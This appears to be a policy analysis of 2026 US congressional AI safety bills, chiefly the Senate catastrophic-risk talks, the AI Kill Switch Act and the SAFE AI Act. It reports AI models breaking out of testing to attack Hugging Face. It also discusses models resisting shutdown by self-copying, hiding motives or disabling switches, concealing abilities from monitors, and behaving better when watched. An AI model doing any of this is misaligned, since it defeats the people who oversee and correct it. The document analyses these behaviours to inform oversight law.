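While the FRONTIER Act was pending in a House committee, three senators were negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risk. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled.

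### The earlier Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune and Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. Their cosponsors included two Democrats, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

That bill sorted AI systems by their use and had no compute threshold. A company using AI in decisions about housing, jobs, credit or health care would have had to report to the Commerce Department on the system's design and safety. The duties were heavier for systems with a "critical impact," such as those that run critical infrastructure. Companies would have had to assess their risks before release and certify for themselves that the systems met federal testing standards. The bill was closer to Colorado's law on high-risk uses than to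 SB 1047.

Aides told Roll Call that the 2026 bill built on the earlier one. Under the reported terms, the negotiators kept the Commerce Department in charge but changed most of the rest. The new bill would cover the most advanced models regardless of how they were used, and let government auditors test them.

Joining these talks was a large shift for Cruz. In September 2025 he had proposed what he called a "light-touch" framework, with a bill that would let companies request two-year waivers from some federal regulations. One of the framework's five pillars was to prevent burdensome state AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). As chairman, he could give the new bill a markup, which made him the most useful Republican to have in the talks, second only to Thune. Stan reported that Cruz had canceled a markup before the August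 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

### The incidents and the warnings

The summer's breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including the attack on Hugging Face, had already alarmed some members of Congress. In the second week of September, several current and former employees of the two companies warned publicly about the products they had helped build.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew the most attention when he announced his resignation and said that people who build AI sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters). Coxon also warned that the whole industry was rushing to build systems that can improve themselves, according to Senator Gallego's office (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Leaders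 of some of the largest companies called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14.

Coxon's statement is good evidence of what people inside these companies believe, because he worked with them and gave up his job, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. The quoted words don't explain how a model could kill everyone, and a senator has no way to check them. By contrast, investigators could document what the models did in the summer's incidents, but the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

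Members of Congress relied on different parts of this record. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal emphasized the hacking, while Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, cited Coxon. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, planned a closed briefing for both parties with speakers including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

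### The reported draft

The senators had published no text by mid-September, and nearly every specific term reported from their draft comes from anonymous sources. Reuters reported most of these terms in two articles, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), published on September 11, and the September 14 article that quoted Coxon.

| Reported provision | Who described it to Reuters |
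|---|---|
| A duty of care for AI developers | Two Senate aides |
| Power for the Commerce Secretary to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| Power for the government to block a model's release | A Senate aide and another person familiar with the talks |
| A role for federal courts when the government blocks a model | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
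| A bar on state laws covering certain risks | Two Senate aides, and later an aide and another lobbyist |

Each item has at least two sources, and the two reports agree, so the outline is probably accurate for that week. But the terms were still under negotiation. Aides and lobbyists also have their own reasons to describe a draft, such as building support for a provision or alarming its opponents.

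Senator Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Senators Thune and Klobuchar on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race.

Cruz's description leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control. If it was complete, the bill would not have dealt with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which had done much to put AI on the Senate's agenda. The aides spoke more broadly of catastrophic risks and gave weapons only as an example.

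The power to demand proof would have let the government check a company's precautions before anyone was hurt. For example, if a developer was about to release a model that was very good at finding unknown software flaws, the Commerce Secretary could have asked what the company had done to keep criminals from using it, and sent auditors to test the model if the answer was inadequate. Rozen could not immediately determine what would count as "reasonable." Opponents of SB 1047 had complained about the same uncertainty. Regular requests from the secretary might have reduced it over time by showing companies what the government expected.

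This power would also have depended on the secretary's willingness to use it, since a secretary who considered the danger exaggerated could have chosen not to send auditors. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill at least requires every covered developer to take part in a testing program.

The reports do not explain how the power to block models would work. If the government had to persuade a judge first, a company could release its model and keep selling it until the government won. If the government could act alone and the company had to sue, the model would stay off the market during the case. Rozen reported that companies could challenge a decision to block a model, which fits the second version better, but negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

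The bar on state laws seems to have been narrow. One aide gave the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons as an example of a risk that states could no longer regulate. California's SB 53 covers both that risk and loss of control. If the bar had applied only to weapons, California could still have required a company to explain how it keeps a model under control, but not how it tests whether the model can help make a pathogen. States would have kept more authority over loss of control than under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act.

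### Cantwell's objections

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations. She posted her concerns on X on September 9. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the bill as the most likely vehicle for action that year but expected it to face difficulty because senators disagreed about how far it should go.

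Cantwell wanted the law to require national laboratory scientists to test the most powerful models for their ability to support cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. The reported draft would have allowed, but not required, the Commerce Secretary to send auditors. The difference mattered because the draft would have left the amount of testing to an administration whose president called the danger a hoax.

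She also differed with the negotiators over who should run the tests, which Stan presented as the main fight. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, while CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has more experience with AI companies. But Cantwell had also supported CAISI. In February 2026 she and three colleagues from both parties reintroduced a bill to write it into law, according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One obvious compromise would have been for CAISI to manage the program and the laboratories to carry out the classified tests.

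Preemption was harder to settle. Cantwell opposed it if the federal standard was too weak, so a deal was possible in principle. But Cruz had spent more than a year trying to stop state AI laws, and Cantwell had led the fight against his moratorium. Each had reason to wait for the other to concede. A bill needed at least seven Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and those votes would have been hard to find if the committee's senior Democrat called the text inadequate.

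### Johnson, Trump and the Republican leadership

Congress also had little time left before the November 3 election. When the talks became public, the House had one week of work scheduled before then and the Senate about three. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

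Johnson thought Congress should leave the matter to the companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on September 15, adding that companies wanting to slow down should do so. He warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its advantage over China.

The Senate draft would have let the government block particular models, but nobody had reported that it included a moratorium. Competition also weakens Johnson's case for self-regulation. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals, so its leaders may not slow down even if they sincerely want to. A law applies to all American companies at once, but not to Chinese ones. Johnson's argument is stronger on this point, because a long delay to American models could help their foreign competitors.

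President Trump went further in posts on September 14, dismissing the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax and comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. The question seems meant to discredit the warnings, but it can also support them, since executives do not usually ask for costly rules without a reason. They may hope the rules will hurt smaller rivals more, which is the old charge of regulatory capture, but that explanation does not fit Coxon, who had resigned.

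Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His administration had used its regulatory power against Anthropic in June, but criminal law is less useful for preventing accidents. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, and a company may not have intended for its model to break out of a test. Rozen took the post as a sign that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules.

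Other Republicans were mostly doubtful or noncommittal. Thune said he thought his bill was the right approach but would have to see whether it got "any traction." John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to regulate itself first, after which Congress might write some of the industry's rules into law. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, the day after the stock market fell.

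Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 there was almost no chance of a vote before the election. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who was promoting a short bill on shutting models down, told them that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and January.

### The standstill and the AI Safety Board bill

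Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill in late September. Cruz said he wanted to move forward but that the two sides did not yet agree, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Their report appeared on September 29. That day Democrats tried to bypass the committee when Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and provide access to new models 45 days before their release. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill.

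Warner is unlikely to have expected to succeed. The bill had not gone through markup, so no senator had been able to amend it, and passing it would have ended the bargaining over Cruz's draft. But the attempt put a Republican objection on the record five weeks before an election. It also showed that a legal requirement for early access could not pass quickly, even though the Trump administration was seeking such access from companies.

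### Early access, export controls and the accord

Opponents of a new law could point to existing executive action. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system.

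The main reason is that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Export controls restrict what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners, so they can also take a model off the domestic market if the company cannot reliably separate its American users from foreign ones. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

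For 19 days, the government did to Anthropic roughly what the Senate draft would have allowed it to do by statute. The draft would have protected a company better, because the company could have challenged the decision in federal court, whereas the main export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. That statute was also written to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it gives officials no test for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use in the United States.

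Five Democratic senators, including Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask what its policy was on limiting access to models. They argued that its approach was creating uncertainty for the industry and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

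In mid-September, Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. By September 29, according to the Associated Press, Trump was saying that top technology companies had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development and promising that the government would not limit that development. A voluntary accord can produce results faster than a statute, but it cannot bind a company that did not sign it. If a signatory publicly breaks its word, the Federal Trade Commission may bring a deception claim against it.

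The accord probably did not cause the Senate talks to fail. Cantwell's objections were public by September 9, and Everett and Gold had reported on September 16 that the chance of action before the election was nearly gone. More likely, the accord and the early-access system made inaction easier to defend. A Republican who did not want to oppose the president could say that the government already had early access to the models and that the companies had promised to act responsibly.

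Hawley and the five Democrats saw the same measures as strengthening the case for a law. The action against Anthropic gave the industry its own reason to prefer a statute, since it showed that companies could face restrictions even without an AI law. On balance, the executive measures seem to have eased the pressure on Republican leaders, who controlled the calendar, without persuading the members already asking for a bill.

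### The dispute over a select committee

After Democrats won both chambers in November, their debate turned to how the next Senate should write an AI law. One proposal was a select committee, which the Senate sets up for a particular subject. In September, Gallego had asked Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, to create a bipartisan one at the start of the next Congress. Luján made a similar call on September 29, saying that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

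House Democrats were considering the same idea. Solender reported that Ted Lieu of California had privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan committee if they won the House. IAPP cited a Politico report that the planned House committee would have subpoena power, which would let it compel companies to hand over documents.

Hickenlooper brought the Senate proposal into the contest for majority leader. On November 19 he wrote to the two contenders, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. His letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress. He wanted support for outside evaluators, measures against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves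 more capable without human direction. The next day, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly.

AI bills are scattered across Senate committees. The Commerce Committee has the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, proposals on liability fall more naturally to the Judiciary Committee, and other panels oversee the military and the intelligence agencies. A dedicated committee could help, because members and staff who worked only on AI could learn the subject properly and consider these proposals together.

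The influence of a Senate AI committee would depend on whether it could write legislation. The Select Committee on Intelligence can write bills and send them to the floor, but the Special Committee on Aging can only study problems and make recommendations. An AI committee limited to studies and recommendations would still need the Commerce Committee to act, while one that could write bills would take work from Commerce just as Cantwell, that committee's senior Democrat, was in line to become chair. Hickenlooper seems to have anticipated resistance, since he wrote that the new panel could "complement" existing ones.

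Setting up the committee might also delay the legislation it was meant to speed up. The Senate would have to agree on the committee's members, budget and jurisdiction before it could hire staff. Schumer's AI forums of 2023 were also held outside the regular committees, and they produced a roadmap but no bill. The Thune–Klobuchar bill, which went through a regular committee, got further.

Hickenlooper's reasons for the committee were more partisan than Luján's or Gallego's. He said it would draw attention to AI while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." That argument may appeal to colleagues choosing a leader, but it gives Republicans little reason to take part. By his own count, Democrats could hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate.

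## Bills to shut down dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act

On July 23, 2026, two months before the Senate talks stalled, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a much narrower bill on turning a model off after something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day. By December, three other House members had drafted the SAFE AI Act, which combines emergency orders with federal testing before release.

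### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) appeared days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) linked the two. But the bill's text has a drafting date of July 13, about a week before the disclosure. The drafters were probably thinking of a different kind of accident, which may explain why the bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack.

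The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, the same figure as SB 1047's cost condition, but it sets no threshold for the number of computing operations. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary could therefore add a small model that was good at designing viruses, but could also narrow the law until it covered hardly anyone.

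Within 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Despite its title, the bill does not require a physical switch or a person to operate the controls. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities.

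The Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of the following had happened:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
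- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second trigger requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous," but the bill's text is narrower and applies only after an incident has occurred. If the department learned that a chatbot gave working instructions for a nerve agent, it would have to wait until people died or argue that the chatbot was pursuing a goal its developer had not intended.

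That argument might work, because the fourth trigger is loosely worded. A chatbot that a user has tricked into writing a fraudulent email is arguably pursuing an unintended goal too. On that reading, such incidents happen constantly, and companies would have to report every one. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so the department could not lawfully shut down a major model over one email. But it could miss the serious cases among so many reports.

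All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI was testing the models that attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exclusion does not apply because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing." OpenAI could also point out that an unreleased model has no customers or revenue, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identified one of the models involved as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Lieu cited unauthorized hacks by AI models as the reason to pass the bill that year, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Congress could close this gap by stating that the testing exclusion no longer applies once a model gets out.

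Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for a law about emergencies. A developer could lose control of a model and still comply by telling the government two weeks later. The fines would be heavier than the FRONTIER Act's, at up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order, but there would be no prison terms. A company would not be breaking the law if it corrected a trivial violation or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. The bill would leave state AI laws in place but would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from state and federal public records laws.

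Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a "commonsense safeguard," MacKenzie writes in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Moran argued that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should," but that people must keep the ability to control it. A Republican who dislikes licensing can accept that argument, because the bill would mainly require a company whose models never caused an incident to maintain the ability to restrict them and shut them down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was promoting his own short kill-switch bill that September.

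### What a shutdown can reach

A widely used model runs as many copies at once, often in data centers owned by several companies. The developer can cut off users fairly easily because their requests usually pass through a few entry points it controls. Stopping every copy is harder because the developer needs an accurate list of where they all are, including those that cloud companies run for their own customers. An order under the Lieu–Moran bill binds only "the covered entity at issue," so the department might need a second order for a cloud company. It would have no power over a cloud company that earned less than $500 million from the model.

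AI agents also make shutdown harder. An agent that loses access to its model can't plan anything new, but any programs it has already installed on other people's computers keep running, and someone would still have to find and remove them.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised a deeper objection, that capable models know they might be switched off and can resist by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that they "have already been caught trying all three." Succeeding is much harder than trying. For example, a frontier model needs a lot of specialized hardware, so a copy could not hide on a home computer, though it might run on rented or stolen cloud capacity. The bill treats resistance as grounds for an order, which helps only if the second attempt to shut the model down works. A stronger rule would require regular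 shutdown drills, including some in which testers instruct the model to resist.

None of this works on an open model once people have downloaded it. SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, but the Lieu–Moran bill has no such limit. Read strictly, it could stop a large company from publishing the weights of any covered model, because the company would lose the ability to shut it down. A developer that published weights without selling access to the model would probably fall outside the bill. Lieu spoke on CNBC about "closed-weight models," which suggests that he was not trying to restrict open ones. The department could settle the question when it writes the rules, which must take into account how developers make weights available.

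A shutdown also affects everyone who has built something on the model. If a hospital used a model to sort incoming test results, an order could leave its staff with a backlog within minutes. The bill addresses this mainly by requiring the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may have the same flaw, and a backup from another company may not be able to take on millions of extra users at once.

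When the Secretary issues an order, the company must notify users as far as practicable. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause. Adding that requirement would not slow an order much, and would give the Secretary a reason to try a smaller measure first, such as suspending one group of accounts.

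### Correcting a false alarm

Monitoring software could mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, or an engineer could misread a log. Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on June 1 because of such a mistake. The company has until noon on June 3 to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, so a company that used its full 48 hours could wait until June 8 for an answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the request counts as refused under the bill.

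The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., at any time until July 31. It apparently would not have to wait for the Secretary's answer, and the court could presumably suspend the order under its ordinary powers. This is better for the company than the FRONTIER Act, under which a court could not review the evidence for a provisional order. The company would be worse off in other respects, because it would have no right to a hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and the order would have no expiration date. If the Secretary lost interest and the court was slow, a mistaken order could last for months.

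Under one provision, a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights, so it can restart the model if the alarm turns out to be false. This also preserves evidence that investigators need. However, a model that really is dangerous would continue to exist, and someone could steal it.

Congress would have to reconcile the two July bills if it wanted both. Under one section of the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders unless another statute expressly referred to that section. The Lieu–Moran bill does not mention it, so a company facing an order from Homeland Security could argue that the wrong department had issued it.

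### The SAFE AI Act

Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19, the day Trahan announced her revisions to the FRONTIER Act. They released the full text of a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. With this Congress about to end, work on the bill will almost certainly begin in earnest in the next one.

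All three had worked on AI bills earlier in the year. In March, Beyer and Jacobs joined Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on a bill that would make developers disclose how they build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026)). In August, Maloy put forward her own AI regulation bill (KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026)).

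*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes legislation that would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. Violations would carry civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger." Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the two proposals differ greatly in how closely the government would supervise the companies.

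*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test each model before the company released it or began using it internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, a company could still sell a model that had failed every test.

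Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer chooses the organization that judges it. Government evaluators would avoid that weakness, but they might come to see things as the developer does. American bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, and critics have long complained that this happens to some of them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but the government would need to hire enough of them, and AI companies can pay the same people far more.

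The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is an example, since it had no contract with OpenAI covering the attack and OpenAI had not intended it. Under negligence law, such a victim would normally have to show that the developer had been careless. If the draft removes that burden, developers would be liable even for escapes that reasonable care would not have prevented. That is harsh on careful companies, but it gives them a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

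The most novel provision deals with the speed of AI development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," or on what goes into building frontier models, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and call this the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

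A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because capabilities sometimes jump unexpectedly and a company cannot promise how much better its next model will be. For example, a rule might forbid a company to use more than three times as much computation as in its last large training run, which officials could check against its records. But a limit on computation would do little about an AI system that found a better training method, which is one of the main ways recursive self-improvement might happen. The provision permits CAISI to act but does not require it to, so its effect would depend on whether the people in charge thought the danger was real.

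Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If the president signed it in July 2027, the evaluators and standards would arrive in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards that could survive a court challenge. But a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, which suggests Congress could introduce at least some of the checks much sooner.

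Like Trahan's revision, the draft would set a federal floor. Jacobs wanted states to be able to adopt stronger protections, and Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Maloy's support matters because Republican leaders had spent 18 months trying to bar state AI laws, and most proposed deals were based on the assumption that Republicans would accept federal duties only in exchange for a ceiling on state rules. Her position suggests another possible bargain, in which a Republican accepts federal duties partly because they leave her state's powers alone. But she is only one member, and Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

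### Licenses, pauses and bans

Strictness alone does not explain which proposals have bipartisan sponsors. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate without a Republican partner. It would require approval before an advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. They judge the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, to be the stronger bill. Schiff's bill would make every developer wait for a license, while the SAFE draft seems to put more of the burden on the government to block a model. That difference might not matter much to a company whose model has failed the federal standards.

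Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has called for a more drastic pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but his proposal has not gained bipartisan support. It would stop development even if no one had shown that a particular model was dangerous, whereas the Lieu–Moran bill requires an incident and the SAFE draft relies largely on tests and standards.

A serious argument for the government to act before anyone builds a superintelligent system is that such a system might defeat both shutdown orders and tests. A shutdown order works only if the developer can still control the system, and a test works only if the system does not behave better when it knows someone is watching. The usual reply is that a pause would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, as Speaker Johnson warned. A ban also needs a definition that a court could apply before the system exists. The Hawley–Blumenthal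 bill attempts this with a three-part test for superintelligence, but phrases such as "most areas of thinking" would be hard to enforce against a company halfway through training a system.

The parties are closer than the word "ban" suggests. Hawley, a Republican, has sponsored a bill under which officials would propose ways to prevent superintelligence, and Maloy has put her name to a draft that would let officials slow the growth of AI capabilities and keep humans in charge of AI research. Both proposals would leave the decision to officials, who could change course if the evidence changed or the president told them to, whereas Sanders wants Congress to decide now.

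## Who supports and opposes these bills, and why

On September 15, 2026, the day after President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, hosted a Washington conference featuring both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, saw a real desire there to take on the AI industry but no clear way to act on it. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, drew loud applause when he called to "ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." Lori Trahan defended the much milder FRONTIER Act, which she said should "just be the start," Roll Call reported.

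### Republican supporters

Mitt Romney's group worried mainly about hostile states and terrorists, and some House Republicans now make a similar case. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican and former FBI agent, and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, lead the House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus. On September 24, they and the caucus's AI working group wrote to Trump as he met China's president, Xi Jinping. They asked for closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for using AI to attack American infrastructure (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). Opponents of AI rules often argue that China would ignore such rules, and coordinating with China is one possible response to that concern.

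Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, has sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. The bill would have the government's standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and cutting off their access. Gottheimer called untracked agents a "five-alarm security risk," according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

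Populists such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn are motivated by distrust of AI companies, and talk more about workers, children and artists than about weapons. That distrust does not always lead to support for a bill. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, complained that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws that are supposed to regulate them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek.

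After the midterms, some Republicans also had an electoral reason to support AI safety legislation. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, published two days after the vote, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, wrote that the party had lost ground on AI safety. He wanted Congress to turn Trump's accord with the AI companies into law. Such a law would probably be mild, because the companies have already agreed to the terms, but it would also bind companies that did not sign the accord.

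Religious and family groups have mostly supported the general aim of these bills. In May 2025, before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Trump to develop useful AI tools but avoid machines smarter than humans that nobody could control. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage, went further in 2026, signing a letter with specific demands.

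### Democratic supporters

Democrats more often present AI as a consumer protection issue. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) writes that voters are asking who is responsible when an AI agent injures someone without human direction, and whether their jobs will exist in five years. She sees an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" and treats a law on that risk as the first step, before addressing liability and jobs. A Republican who wants only the first step could support her bill and still worry that it will lead to the others.

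Members who want the same duty can also disagree about who should enforce it. Trahan told the Washington conference that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it," instead of inside the national security agencies. Someone worried mainly about foreign spies might prefer the national security agencies because they work in secret.

Members of both parties agreed that Congress should act soon. On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Fitzpatrick and Jay Obernolte, wrote to House leaders asking for a response to the summer's "warning shots before true catastrophes occur," but not for a particular bill. They said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and others were ready for committees to consider, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House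 Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

### The advocates' letter of September 16

The same day, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate, where John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their bill. They set out what they called the minimum they would expect from a federal law:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
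- Independent evaluators should examine models before companies release them or use them internally, and the audits should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a floor that states can exceed.

No bill in Congress at the time met all three demands. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave state laws in place and require testing, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let an official set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, but only very large developers would need continuing outside assessment, and section 9 would restrict the states. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released as a draft in December, comes much closer to meeting the demands. Trahan has also moved toward them, writing that her revised bill would give evaluators "embedded access" to the largest laboratories and let the government pause a model whose developer had not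 done enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

The signers work on very different subjects, but all signed a statement that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worry about human extinction. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen defend consumers, Common Sense Media focuses on children, and Issue One works on money in politics. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

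The organizations on the list are less varied politically. The Institute for Family Studies is clearly conservative, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican strategist, but most of the other well-known groups are nonpartisan or lean left. The list includes no AI companies, labor unions or churches.

The letter also leaves the hardest choices open. It does not specify a compute threshold, name an agency to do the work or say whether a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model. It mentions whistleblowers and children's chatbots only as other issues that deserve attention. These omissions probably made it easier for so many groups to sign, but a senator drafting a bill would have to settle the threshold, the agency and the approval question, even if the bill left out whistleblowers and chatbots.

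### Opponents in government and industry

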